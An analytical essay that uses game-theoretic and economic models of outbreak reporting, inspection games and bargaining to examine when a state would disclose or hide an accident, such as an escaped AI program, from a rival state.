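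Marinovic and Varas also consider an investigator who decides how hard to look and earns a reward for proving concealment. Some concealment then remains however large the penalty is. If the manager always confessed, the investigator would have nothing to find and would stop looking, and the manager could then hide bad news safely. B's intelligence services may search for reasons other than a reward, but they too would have reason to spend their time elsewhere if A never seemed to hide anything.

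## What do economic models of outbreak reporting show?

In the models so far, chance determined whether A knew its own safety record. In practice a government decides how hard to look for problems, and one that would hide bad news has less reason to look for it. Economists have modelled this decision for outbreaks of infectious disease. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) begins with SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from southern China to some 30 countries in 2003. Authorities in Guangdong province told the health ministry in Beijing about a cluster of cases in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, until February 2003.

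### Sanctions against medical help

The game has three players. A source country may have an outbreak, meaning a local infection of a few people that could grow into a national epidemic. Its trading partners, which act as one player, can restrict trade and travel. WHO can subsidise the country's surveillance and send medical help, but it has no power to punish. They move in this order:

1. WHO offers a subsidy for surveillance, and the source country decides how much of its own money to add.
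2. An outbreak happens or does not. If it does, surveillance detects it with a probability that rises with spending.
3. A country that has detected an outbreak decides whether to report it.
4. After a report, WHO sends help and the trading partners impose sanctions, each without coordinating with the other.
5. The outbreak becomes an epidemic or it does not. Medical help makes an epidemic less likely, and sanctions reduce the number of people it kills abroad.

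Only the source country knows how likely an outbreak was, what it spent on surveillance and what it found. It can prove that a test was positive but not that one was negative, because negative results are easy to fake.

The country reports an outbreak if

S ≤ [p₁(0) − p₁(c)] × y,

where S is what the sanctions cost it, y is its loss from an epidemic in the same units, and p₁(c) is the probability of an epidemic when WHO sends an amount of help c. The right-hand side is the loss that help can be expected to prevent. S is therefore a kind of disclosure cost, D, and the right-hand side is a kind of h.

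Suppose an epidemic would cost the country 100, and the help it gets by reporting an outbreak would lower the probability of an epidemic from 50% to 30%. That help is worth 20, so the country reports if sanctions would cost it 15 and stays silent if they would cost it 25. Neither the likelihood of an outbreak nor the subsidy for surveillance affects this decision, because the country has already found the outbreak when it decides.

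Peru's losses in 1991 illustrate how large S can be. When Peru reported cholera, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food products, and it lost $790 million in food sales and tourism. Malani and Laxminarayan note that this far exceeded the epidemic's cost to Peru in health and productivity. If help lowers the probability of an epidemic by 20 percentage points, as in the example, sanctions of that size would deter any country that expected an epidemic to cost it less than about $4 billion. The US National Research Council, in *Incentives for Disease Surveillance, Reporting, and Response* (2009), judges that medical help is often worth several orders of magnitude less than what sanctions take away. But Peru did report, and the Council cites it as a country protecting its reputation for reliability, a motive the model does not include.

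### Choosing not to look

The value of surveillance depends on what the country will do with the results. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an outbreak, and extra spending would raise the probability of detecting it from 50% to 80%. If sanctions cost 15, detecting and reporting an outbreak leaves the country 5 better off, so the extra surveillance is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.15. If sanctions cost 5, it is worth 0.45. If they cost 25, it is worth nothing, because the country would hide any outbreak it found.

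In this model, a country that plans to stay silent therefore spends nothing on surveillance. This is partly because Malani and Laxminarayan assume it has no medical resources of its own, and they acknowledge that a country able to fight the outbreak itself would still spend on surveillance. An accident such as the escaped AI program is closer to that case, because A's engineers can respond to it without B. A would still look for dangers to itself but would have little reason to look for dangers that fall mainly on others.

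Subsidizing a country's disease surveillance doesn't help much. In Laxminarayan and Malani's 2006 draft, a subsidy generally replaces the country's own spending. If a country wants to spend 3 in total and WHO gives it 1, it cuts its own contribution to 2. Total surveillance rises only if the subsidy exceeds what the country would have spent alone. WHO could instead insist that its own doctors run the tests, so that the country cannot hide the results. But a country that fears sanctions would then cut its own surveillance further, to avoid finding outbreaks that would be reported.

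This undermines the reassurance that B might take from a long silence. In Dye's model, A has a fixed probability of knowing its own record, and B knows that probability. If A instead chooses the probability in private, B has to infer how hard A has looked from how much A would gain by finding something.

### Why promises and threats carry little weight

WHO would like to promise generous help to any country that reports an outbreak, and trading partners would like to promise mild sanctions, but the country has no reason to believe either promise. Once the outbreak is public, WHO will send help only up to the point where more would cost more than it saves, and the partners will impose whatever sanctions protect them best. If the country needs help worth 25 before it will report, but expects WHO to send only 20, it won't report. WHO also can't credibly threaten to withhold help from a country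 that reports late, because it will still want to stop the outbreak. This is the same commitment problem that kept A silent in the first game.

Threats to punish concealment fail for a different reason. The 2006 draft assumes that outsiders learn of a hidden outbreak only when it has become an epidemic. By then the country has lost lives and trade, so further sanctions add little to its losses, and foreign governments may find it politically impossible to punish a population in the middle of an epidemic. Withdrawing development aid would hurt more, but donors would first have to give every country, including those that never have an outbreak, enough aid for its withdrawal to deter concealment.

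Both difficulties are weaker between rivals. A state that hid an accident and then contained it still has a lot to lose when the truth comes out, and its rival may be willing to punish it.

### How suspicion changes the decision

Trading partners also restrict trade with countries that have reported nothing. If a country that stays silent faces a preemptive sanction costing R, it weighs the help against S − R instead of S, so it is more willing to report. If the help is worth 20 and the sanctions for reporting cost 25, the country would report when the preemptive sanction costs more than 5.

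As with A's accidents, a country loses little by staying silent if outbreaks are rare. Suppose restrictions are proportional to the partners' suspicion, and cost the country 25 when the partners are certain of an outbreak. If outbreaks occur in 40 months out of 100, and the country finds and reports half of them, 20 of its 80 silent months contain an outbreak it missed. The restrictions in a silent month then cost a quarter of 25, or 6.25, which is enough to make the country report. Preemptive sanctions therefore work best on countries that others already consider dangerous.

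Suspicion between neighbours may have prompted some countries to declare avian flu in 2004. The National Research Council notes that Indonesia had unofficially detected the disease in August 2003 but declared it only on 25 January 2004. Vietnam, Laos, Thailand and Cambodia had all declared it in the previous 17 days, and the Council thinks this timing is very unlikely to reflect when the disease arrived. A neighbour's report makes a country that has reported nothing look more suspect, so one declaration could have set off the others. But the Council also blames poor laboratories and political pressure from the poultry trade.

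Malani and Laxminarayan give many examples of preemptive sanctions, though not all involve a country that has reported no outbreak. US beef exports fell 80% in 2003 after the discovery of mad cow disease, and they count this as preemptive because no human had caught it. Poultry consumption in France fell 20% in 2006 before the country had found any avian flu, which is closer to what the model describes.

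Preemptive sanctions also give countries a reason to accept a WHO audit that confirms negative results. Suppose four countries have outbreak probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, but others can't tell them apart. Partners assume each has the average probability, 20%, so each loses 5 to sanctions. An audited country loses 25 if it has an outbreak and nothing otherwise, so the safest country expects to lose 1.25 and the next safest 2.5. Both accept an audit. The average probability for the other two then rises to 32.5% and their loss to about 8, so the country at 20% also accepts, leaving only the riskiest unaudited.

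The same unraveling occurs here, except that the countries agree to the audit before they know whether they will have an outbreak. A country that would hide any outbreak it found can still prefer to give up that option.

### Better tests and better rumours

Malani and Laxminarayan show that better diagnostic tests may not lead to more reporting. A more reliable test makes a report more alarming and silence more reassuring, so trading partners punish countries more for reporting and less for staying silent.

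Suppose outbreaks occur in 10 months out of 100, restrictions are again proportional to suspicion, and help is worth 20 if the outbreak is real and nothing if the alarm is false.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreaks detected | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| False alarms | 18 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 22% | 90% |
| Cost of reporting an alarm | 5.4 | 22.5 |
| Cost of silence, if the country usually reports | 1.6 | 0.3 |
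| Expected value of help | 4.3 | 18 |

With the old test, reporting adds 3.8 to the country's losses and brings help worth 4.3, so the country reports. With the new test, reporting adds about 22 and brings help worth 18, so it hides the alarm. It would still hide the alarm if its partners expected concealment, because silence would then add 2.5 to its losses and reporting would add another 20, which is more than the help is worth. With the better test, WHO hears about no outbreaks instead of five, and the country has no more reason to pay for testing.

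The general result is less clear-cut than the example, because better tests also lead WHO to send more help and spare the country the cost of false alarms. Malani and Laxminarayan find that the overall effect on reporting can go either way. In their 2006 draft, where the sanction after a report has a fixed size, they had argued that reducing false alarms would encourage reporting. Better tests can discourage reporting only when the sanction depends on their accuracy. The 2007 paper is unfinished, and the relevant proof contains a note to check it, so this result deserves less confidence than the reporting condition.

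Partners also learn about outbreaks from rumours, such as press leaks, which the source country cannot suppress. Suppose the country with outbreaks in 40 months out of 100, which reported because silence cost it 6.25, now has rumours in 36 of those 40 months and in 6 of the other 60. In a month with rumours, silence costs almost 19, so the country readily reports, and surveillance is more valuable than before. In a month without them, partners assume there is probably no outbreak and silence costs 0.9, so the country now hides any outbreak it finds, and surveillance is worthless.

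The introduction to the 2007 paper claims that more reliable rumours reduce investment in surveillance, but in the formal model the effect is ambiguous without further assumptions. Under those assumptions, when rumours catch more outbreaks, countries that report only when there are no rumours invest less in detection, and countries that report only when there are rumours invest more.

The published version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan 2011), models reporting as a signaling game in which the country has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. It keeps the finding about preemptive sanctions. Its abstract is more cautious about technology than the earlier version, saying that better detection "may not promote" disclosure and that informal surveillance is less likely to discourage reporting.

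### The meningitis test

Two policy changes allowed a test of the basic trade-off. After an outbreak of meningitis during the 1987 Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988. The vaccine cost $55, which many could not afford, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where the disease was common. This gave governments a reason not to report cases, since doing so might make the pilgrimage harder for their own citizens. In 1996, after a large epidemic in Africa, WHO set up a group that rewarded reporting by supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show their case numbers had crossed an epidemic threshold.

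Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, collected meningitis reports from 54 African countries for 1966 to 2002. For 1980 onward, they measured the yearly change in the share of countries reporting any cases and compared it with the change for measles, which neither policy covered.

| Change in the yearly trend, in percentage points | Hajj rule | Vaccine supply |
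|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Measles | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Meningitis compared with measles | −3.4 | +6.6 |

In a group of 54 countries, a drop of 5 percentage points means nearly three fewer countries report each year, and a rise of 6.2 points means more than three additional countries do. The changes in measles reporting were not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the reward than for the penalty, because the effect of the Hajj rule is only marginally significant when measles is the comparison.

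The countries that stopped reporting mostly had few cases, so the total number of reported cases did not fall significantly. Reporting dropped much less in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries with a history of epidemics. Laxminarayan and colleagues suggest that Saudi Arabia would not have believed a claim of no cases from a country in the belt, whereas a country with a small problem could plausibly claim to have none. This fits the models of silence, in which concealment works only if an innocent explanation is available.

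Nobody observed the outbreaks directly, so a country that reported nothing may have had no cases. Reports began to fall after 1988, just after a major epidemic, and such epidemics recur every 5 to 12 years, so some decline would have been natural. Comparing with measles reports cannot correct for this cycle, which is peculiar to meningitis. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that if vaccination had reduced the disease, reports should also have dropped in the countries with the most cases, and that readily available vaccine after 1996 should have lowered reports, not raised them. WHO also introduced a standard reporting method along with the vaccine supply, which could account for some of the rise. However, the researchers expected the method to matter most inside the meningitis belt, and the rise was larger outside it. They also find a larger Hajj effect in Muslim countries than in non-Muslim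 ones, but they count any country that is more than 1% Muslim as Muslim, which leaves only six in the other group. They caution that an observational study cannot prove causation.

The vaccine scheme also made WHO's promise of help more credible, because governments could rely on a standing arrangement with a published condition for receiving vaccine instead of trusting WHO to be generous after the next outbreak. A hesitant government may value help arranged before an accident more than a larger offer that still needs approval.

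### Who gets help and who gets banned

Malani and Laxminarayan treat trading partners as one group that reacts to every source country in the same way. Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, drops this assumption. The variable α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the source country is integrated with the powerful states that respond to its outbreak, and sets how much weight they give to the source country's welfare. These states choose how much help to send and how tightly to restrict trade. WHO also knows about the outbreak and can publish the news itself.

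With one choice of the model's cost figures, other states that are certain an outbreak is severe send help worth (1 + α)/2 and impose bans costing the affected country 1 − α, where α measures how well integrated that country is. A well-integrated country with α = 0.8 receives 0.9 in help and loses 0.2 to bans, so it reports. An isolated one with α = 0.1 receives 0.55 and loses 0.9, so it stays silent. Countries report when α is above 1/3. But if WHO will publish the news anyway, the isolated country also reports, because it suffers the bans either way and would lose some reputation if it stayed silent and WHO contradicted it.

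A reform of the International Health Regulations, agreed in 2005, gave WHO the power to publish without a government's consent. Ge finds that reporting then rose among states isolated from the United States and its allies, but not among those isolated from China or Russia. According to the 2024 draft of Ge's paper, reporting is measured by the number of Disease Outbreak News notices, which appear only after the country concerned has confirmed the outbreak. A rise could therefore mean that governments confirmed more outbreaks WHO already knew about, rather than volunteering more information. The reform also widened the range of events that countries must report, though this alone would not explain why isolated states changed more than others.

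Governments may also exaggerate. Saak and Hennessy (2016), in *A model of reporting and controlling outbreaks by public health agencies*, study local agencies that compete for a limited supply of tests from a higher authority. An agency that reports symptoms is more likely to get tests, which help it decide on control measures. But a neighbour left without tests takes fewer precautions and may let the disease spread back. Agencies over-report symptoms when control measures are cheap, report truthfully when their cost is moderate, and under-report when they are expensive. The authority may do best to subsidise or tax requests for tests, depending on the circumstances. Rival states could similarly raise doubtful alarms to get scarce help, although a state that expects punishment for every report has less reason to send one.

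*Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) adds losses from public panic and finds that a country is more willing to report truthfully when the game repeats forever than when it is played once.

### When the trading partner is a rival

In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, cutting off trade costs the trading partners as much as it costs the source country, so the partners stop adding sanctions when more would cost them more than the protection is worth. A rival that gains from the source country's losses recovers part of that cost, so it imposes heavier sanctions.

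Ge does not allow α to be negative, but extending the formulas to negative values shows how much this matters. Suppose B counts half of any loss to A as a gain to itself, so that α is −0.5. Help falls to 0.25, and B would like to impose bans costing 1.5, more than the maximum of 1. A loses 0.75 on balance by reporting, compared with 0.35 for the isolated country above. B still sends some help because the outbreak threatens B too. If the same accident endangered B twice as much, help would rise to 0.75 and A's net loss would shrink to 0.25. A can therefore expect little help from a rival after an accident that hurts only A.

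Rival states may also have no equivalent of the WHO. In the disease models, one body offers help and others impose sanctions, and Malani and Laxminarayan blame part of the problem on their failure to coordinate. Between rivals, B controls both, so it could in principle offer A help and restraint together in exchange for a warning. But B would still face the commitment problem.

Restrictions that B imposes whatever A does give A no reason to accept an audit, but they reduce what A loses by reporting. Suppose the harshest restrictions B could impose would cost A 25, and B already imposes restrictions costing 20 for unrelated reasons. A report can then cost A at most 5 more. Rivals that still trade heavily may therefore have more to lose from each other's reactions than rivals that have already cut most of their ties, although rivals with few ties can also expect less help from each other.

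Rivalry also changes the source country's incentives. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that this country ignores deaths abroad, which already leads it to spend too little on surveillance. A rival may instead see harm to the other side as an advantage. If A counts half of B's losses as its own gain, a warning that spares B a loss of 6 leaves A worse off by another 3, even before B responds. A would also have less reason to look for hazards likely to do most of their damage in B.

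## How do the chance of detection and the size of the penalty change concealment?

Threats to punish concealment achieved little in the outbreak models, but they may work better between rivals. Their effect depends on the penalty for concealment, F, and the probability of detection, q, which was zero in the game between the two governments.

### The disclosure threshold

A discloses an accident if its payoff from doing so, h − D, is at least its expected payoff from concealment, −q(D + F). This rearranges to

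q ≥ (D − h) / (D + F).

The right-hand side is the disclosure threshold, the lowest chance of detection at which A prefers to disclose. With D = 10 and h = 2, as before, a warning leaves A 8 worse off. If F is 5, exposure leaves A 15 worse off, so the threshold is 8/15, or 0.53.

| | D | h | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | 10 | 2 | 30 | 0.20 |
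| Heavier punishment for the accident itself | 20 | 2 | 5 | 0.72 |
| More help for a state that warns | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Milder punishment for a state that confesses | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.20 |

A larger penalty for concealment makes A more willing to disclose, but a larger penalty for the accident itself makes it less willing. A loses D for certain if it discloses, but when it conceals, it loses D only if others find out. If q is 0.6 and D is 10, A loses 8 by disclosing and an average of 9 by concealing, so it discloses. If D doubles to 20, A loses 18 by disclosing and an average of 15 by concealing, so it conceals. A government that imposes harsh sanctions to show how seriously it takes accidents will therefore hear about fewer of them. To bring the threshold for disclosure back down to a 0.53 chance of detection, it would have to raise F from 5 to almost 14.

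In the last row of the table, B halves the loss it imposes on a state that confesses, but a state caught hiding an accident still loses 15 in total, as in the starting case. F, the amount A loses beyond D, is therefore 10. The threshold falls to 0.20, the same as when F rises to 30, so taking 5 off the punishment for confessing lowers the threshold here as much as adding 25 to the punishment for hiding.

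Large accidents are usually harder to hide, and that can outweigh their higher D. After a reactor meltdown with q = 0.9, D = 20 and h = 4, A discloses because q is above the threshold of 0.64. After a small laboratory fire with q = 0.1, D = 2 and no benefit from a warning, q is below the threshold of 0.29, so A conceals the fire.

The rule belongs to a tradition that began with *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if it brings more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources, so raising either the probability of conviction or the punishment reduces crime. Police and courts cost money, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, society saves by catching very few of them and punishing them very severely. For A, hiding an accident is no better than reporting it if q is 0.5 and F is 6, or if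 q is 0.1 and F is 70.

Becker gives two reasons why this saving may not be available. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment seems excessive, and other governments might likewise refuse to impose a penalty of 70. Offenders may also like risk, in which case a higher chance of conviction deters them more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment. The reverse is true for risk-averse offenders, so leaders who dread a large loss would respond more to F. Leaders who expect to lose office whenever an accident becomes known may have little more to fear from a bigger penalty, so they would respond more to q.

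### When the rival chooses whether to look

So far q has been a fixed number. But if B's investigators are the ones who might find a hidden accident, q depends on how often B sends them, and B decides that partly by guessing how often A hides accidents. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent like the weather, which doesn't respond to what people do. In his example, a driver is deciding whether to speed, and the police patrol less if everyone obeys the limit.

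Inspection games model this situation. Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening each month, and A knows about every accident. After a month in which A reports no accident, B can investigate, which always uncovers a hidden one. A discovery raises B's payoff by 100 and an investigation lowers it by 5, so B investigates only if it thinks the chance of a hidden accident is at least 5%. As before, D is 10, h is 2 and F is 5.

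In equilibrium, A hides some accidents and B investigates some of the time, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If A reported every accident, B would stop investigating, like the investigator in Marinovic and Varas's model, and A would then start hiding accidents. If A hid every accident, B would put the chance of a hidden accident at 10% after a silent month, which is high enough that it would always investigate. A would then lose 15 by hiding an accident and 8 by reporting it, so it would start reporting.

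To find how often A hides its accidents, look at B's choice. Call the share of accidents that A hides x. In 100 months there are 90 without an accident and 10x in which A is hiding one. B is indifferent if hidden accidents make up 5% of the silent months:

10x / (90 + 10x) = 0.05, so 9.5x = 4.5 and x = 0.47.

B investigates just often enough to make A indifferent between reporting and hiding. A loses 8 if it reports, and 15 if it hides and B investigates, so B investigates 8/15 of silent months, or 53%. This is the same as the disclosure threshold.

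The penalty F does not appear in the equation for x, the share of accidents A hides, so raising F to 30 leaves x at 47%. B then has to investigate only 20% of the months in which A reports no accident to keep A indifferent between hiding and disclosing. Cutting the cost of an investigation from 5 to 2.5 does lower x, to 23%, because B is then willing to investigate when it sees only a 2.5% chance of a hidden accident.

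| Out of 100 accidents | F = 5 | F = 30 | F = 5, cheaper investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports | 53 | 53 | 77 |
| B uncovers | 25 | 9 | 12 |
| Nobody abroad learns of | 22 | 38 | 11 |

With the heavier penalty, more accidents stay secret for good because B investigates less often. B is no worse off, since what it saves on investigations equals the value of the discoveries it misses. Third countries that relied on B to find out about accidents would be worse off.

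The same calculation works for other values. If p is the chance of an accident and k is the cost of an investigation as a share of what a discovery is worth, then

x = k(1 − p) / [p(1 − k)].

If A has accidents in 20% of months, it hides only 21% of them, because B is quicker to suspect it. If A has accidents in fewer than 5% of months, B never becomes suspicious enough to investigate, so A hides every accident whatever the value of F. As with preemptive sanctions, a good safety record makes concealment easier.

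Rewards don't reduce concealment either, unless the help is worth at least as much as D. Raising h from 2 to 6 cuts the share of silent months that B investigates to 27% but leaves concealment at 47%. Tsebelis similarly concludes that neither heavier penalties nor welfare policies that make honest life more attractive change how often the public breaks the law. They only let the police do less. He accepts that drivers may slow down at first when fines go up, but says the police then enforce less and drivers speed up again. He argues that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the incentives of the police.

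### The replies to Tsebelis

Tsebelis developed the claim further in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), and it provoked a long dispute. He had cited as evidence a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, in which Nagin found too little evidence to confirm that punishment deters crime. Becker had cited studies by Smigel and Ehrlich of seven serious crimes across American states. In those studies, more probable and more severe punishment were both associated with less crime, and probability usually had the larger effect. Finding no effect would fit Tsebelis's theory, but studies too weak to detect a real effect would also find none.

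In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), a published exchange, Bianco objected that the police and the public meet repeatedly, so a game played once is the wrong model. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) argue in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* that even if both sides move at the same time, the result holds only if the players choose among a few separate options and the change in payoffs is small enough.

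Both conditions matter for rival states. B can assign two analysts or two hundred to an investigation, and each further increase in the chance of detection probably costs more than the last. Suppose B's costs lead it to search until the detection probability, q, is ten times its suspicion, so that a suspicion of 5% leads to a detection probability of 50%. With F at 5, A is indifferent between hiding and disclosing when q is 0.53. This requires a suspicion of 5.3%, which means that A hides 51% of its accidents. With F at 30, A is indifferent when q is 0.20, so B's suspicion is 2% and A hides only 18%. The heavier penalty reduces concealment because a light search is enough to deter A, and B is willing to search lightly even when it suspects little.

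If investigations can fail, the effect of raising the penalty depends on the size of the increase. The model in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes a probability that an inspection catches the offender. If investigations cost 2.5 and find half of all hidden accidents, and the penalty F is 5, a state that B always investigates loses 7.5 on average by hiding an accident and 8 by reporting it. The state therefore hides every accident, and B investigates whenever nothing is reported. Once F passes 6, hiding an accident under certain investigation is worse than reporting it, and concealment falls to 47%. Raising F further has no effect on concealment, as in Tsebelis's result.

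Tsebelis answered his critics in *Penalty and Crime* (1993), which reached the same result with more strategies and with players unsure of each other's payoffs. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated groups of citizens and inspectors who copy peers who did better. In very large groups, crime and inspection rates keep circling around Tsebelis's equilibrium. In smaller groups, chance eventually eliminates one strategy, and high penalties make it more likely that crime dies out. Very light penalties also suppress crime, and moderate ones suppress it least. This is weak evidence about two governments, which have no peers to copy, though a rival that relaxes after quiet years and is then caught off guard would follow a similar cycle.

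### When the rival announces its plans

A hides nearly half its accidents because B cannot promise to keep investigating a state that reports everything. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection is that Tsebelis's result fails if the policy-maker moves first. Decades earlier, Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, had assumed that an inspector can announce in advance how likely it is to inspect. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership and consider it a natural fit for inspections. The inspected player cannot openly threaten to break its promise to perform some duty.

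If B announces that it will investigate 54% of silent months, A loses 8.1 on average by hiding an accident and 8 by reporting it, so A reports every accident. Concealment falls from 47% to zero, although B's investigation rate rises only from 53% to 54%.

B's investigations now find nothing. Over 100 months, B investigates about 49 of the 90 months without a report, at a total cost of 243. If a report is worth as much to B as a discovery, the ten reports bring it 1,000, for a net gain of 757. Without the announcement, A reports about half its accidents and B's investigations gain it only enough to cover their cost, so its net gain is 526. A loses 8 per accident in both cases, so the announcement benefits B without making A worse off.

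A larger penalty again helps B. With F at 30, B needs to announce an investigation rate of only 21%, and its net gain rises to about 905. The size of the penalty matters more if accidents are rare. With an accident in only 2 months out of 100 and F at 5, B would spend 265 on investigations to get reports worth 200, so it would not investigate. With F at 30, it would spend about 103 to get the same reports.

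Keeping to the announcement is harder than making it, because after every silent month B knows that an investigation will cost 5 and find nothing. *Commitment versus Flexibility* describes a similar dilemma for an environmental agency. The agency can deter polluters by announcing that it will investigate every spill, however minor, but it must then do more enforcement than the incidents themselves justify. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, finds that a forward-looking inspector does as well as one that can commit. The offenders in that model are a population of short-sighted individuals, however, whereas a rival government can plan ahead and might wait for B's attention to lapse. B's plan would probably be more believable if a permanent inspectorate with its own budget carried it out. A would also have to see that B was keeping to the announced rate, which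 is possible with open inspections but not with espionage.

A fixed number of inspections can run out, leaving a period when concealment is safe. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends a game by Dresher in which an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period and the other side can count them. If B announces six investigations a year and uses the last in September, A can safely hide an accident in October. B avoids this by deciding at random each month whether to investigate.

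False alarms make announced investigations less attractive to A. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies announced inspections that can raise them. If 5% of B's investigations wrongly accuse A of hiding an accident, A loses about 0.4 in each month without an accident, or 36 over 90 such months. That is almost half of the 80 it loses by reporting ten real accidents. A heavier penalty does not reduce this loss, because B investigates less often but each false accusation does more damage.

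The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that in practice the inspected party obeys the rules in the vast majority of cases. That fits the model with announced inspections much better than the model in which A hides 47% of its accidents, although violations that inspectors never find would also look like obedience.

### Accidents that come out by themselves

Hidden accidents also become known without an investigation, through defectors, journalists, satellites or fallout. Tsebelis mentions a related distinction from research on the US Congress. In "police patrols", Congress itself monitors government agencies, while in "fire alarms", citizens and interest groups bring problems to its attention. One theory held that Congress prefers fire alarms because they take less effort, but later research found that fire alarms do not account for most oversight.

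Suppose each hidden accident has a 30% chance of leaking, and a leak is as useful to B as a discovery of its own. If F is 5, A's expected loss from a leak is only 4.5, which is not enough to make it report. B provides the rest of the deterrence by investigating a third of silent months. But an investigation now adds nothing in the 30% of cases that would have leaked anyway, so B needs a suspicion of about 7% to find it worthwhile. A therefore hides 69% of its accidents, up from 47% without leaks. Leaks too weak to deter concealment can increase it, because B can wait for a leak instead of investigating.

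If the penalty F is 30, A's expected penalty from a leak is 12, so A reports every accident and B never has to investigate. A starts reporting every accident when F reaches about 17. A heavier penalty deters concealment here because leaks do not become rarer when A behaves well or when penalties rise. B's investigators may become less vigilant, but wind will still carry radioactive material across the border. Dobrynin made this point to the Politburo after Chernobyl.

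Penalties should therefore deter concealment best for accidents that are likely to be discovered even if no one reports them. A program that has copied itself onto foreign computers may well be found there. But if A's engineers stop the same program before it leaves the laboratory, the only witnesses are A's staff, and q depends almost entirely on whether one of them talks or B investigates.

### Who would punish a great power?

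In Tsebelis's model, the police always prefer to enforce the law when someone breaks it. Similarly, a penalty between states is believable only if some government, on learning of the concealment, would rather punish A than do nothing. Tsebelis applied his model to economic sanctions, where one country decides whether to break a rule and another then decides whether to punish it. He reasons that if the sanction would hurt the first country less than breaking the rule would benefit it, the country breaks the rule every time. If the sanction would hurt the country more, its exact size has no effect on how often the country breaks the rule. This second conclusion assumes that the other country wants to punish every violation it finds.

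Rivals often want to punish, but this does not make F large, because F counts only what A loses by having hidden the accident. In the game of the two governments, B gained 4 from sanctions that cost A 10, so it would impose them after a confession too. If B always punishes as hard as it can, F is zero, and A discloses only if q is at least 0.8. A rival that loses by punishing is less of a problem because it would not punish a confession either, so D would be small and A would need little pressure to disclose.

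F is positive only if a state caught hiding an accident suffers a penalty that a state that confesses avoids. Other countries might stay out of a dispute about an accident but join in against a government that lied about one. Suppose ten of B's allies could together take another 5 from A if each gave up trade worth 0.5. Each might willingly accept that loss to make A honest. But once the truth comes out, the concealment has already happened, and each ally can save its 0.5 by leaving the penalty to the other nine. A great power can also retaliate, and it may be an ally's biggest customer. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto any sanctions the Council proposes against it.

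Exposure can also penalize A by making B more suspicious, even if no one is willing to punish A. Suppose B thinks it equally likely that A's government reports every accident or reports none, and accidents happen in 10% of months. After a silent month, B puts the chance of a hidden accident at 5.3%. If B then catches A hiding one, it learns that A reports none, so it puts the chance at 10% after each later silent month. If B's restrictions lower A's payoff by 10 when B is certain of a hidden accident, and by proportionally less when it only suspects one, exposure lowers A's payoff by about 0.47 more every month. These losses add up to an F of 5 in just under a year. A can expect B to impose the restrictions because they protect B. But the losses would take more than five years to reach 30, and few leaders plan that far ahead. Lost cooperation on other matters could add to the penalty.

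B could instead lower the threshold without allies by punishing a state less if it confesses. If B halved its sanctions after a warning, it would lose about 2 of the 4 it gains from them but receive a warning worth 6. However, B could not make this promise credible in the original game.

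## Why do rival states hide weaknesses when they bargain?

So far D has been an assumed number, usually 10. When two rivals are bargaining over territory, trade or arms limits, part of D comes from the bargaining. An accident that weakens A makes it less able to refuse a bad offer, so B can benefit from the news without imposing a sanction.

Fearon argues that because war is costly, rival states can always divide a disputed prize in a way both prefer to fighting, as long as the prize can be divided and leaders don't enjoy gambling. Rational leaders could look for such a division by telling each other how strong they are, but each also wants the better end of the deal and so has a reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, hide its strength to protect a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor.

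### What an accident does to a bargain

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. If A would win half the time, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A, so it will accept any share of at least 0.4. In what economists call an ultimatum game, B makes one offer, and A must accept it or fight. B offers 0.4 and keeps 0.6.

Now suppose the escaped program has disabled part of A's military network and cut its chance of winning to 0.3. Fighting is then worth only 0.2 to A. If B knew, it would offer 0.2, so disclosure would halve A's share.

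If A says nothing, B has to choose between the two offers. A will accept 0.4 whatever has happened, which leaves B with 0.6. An offer of 0.2 leaves B with 0.8 if there was an accident, but if there was none, A fights and B gets only 0.4. With m for B's suspicion, the low offer is better when

0.8m + 0.4(1 − m) > 0.6, or m > 0.5.

If accidents happen in 20 months out of 100 and A never reports one, B's suspicion stays at 20% and it keeps offering 0.4. Silence does not hurt A until B's suspicion passes 50%, whereas it always did in the models where restrictions grew in proportion to suspicion. A therefore discloses only if B's help is worth at least 0.2, a fifth of the whole prize. If B will not reopen the deal, A needs to keep the secret only until it is signed.

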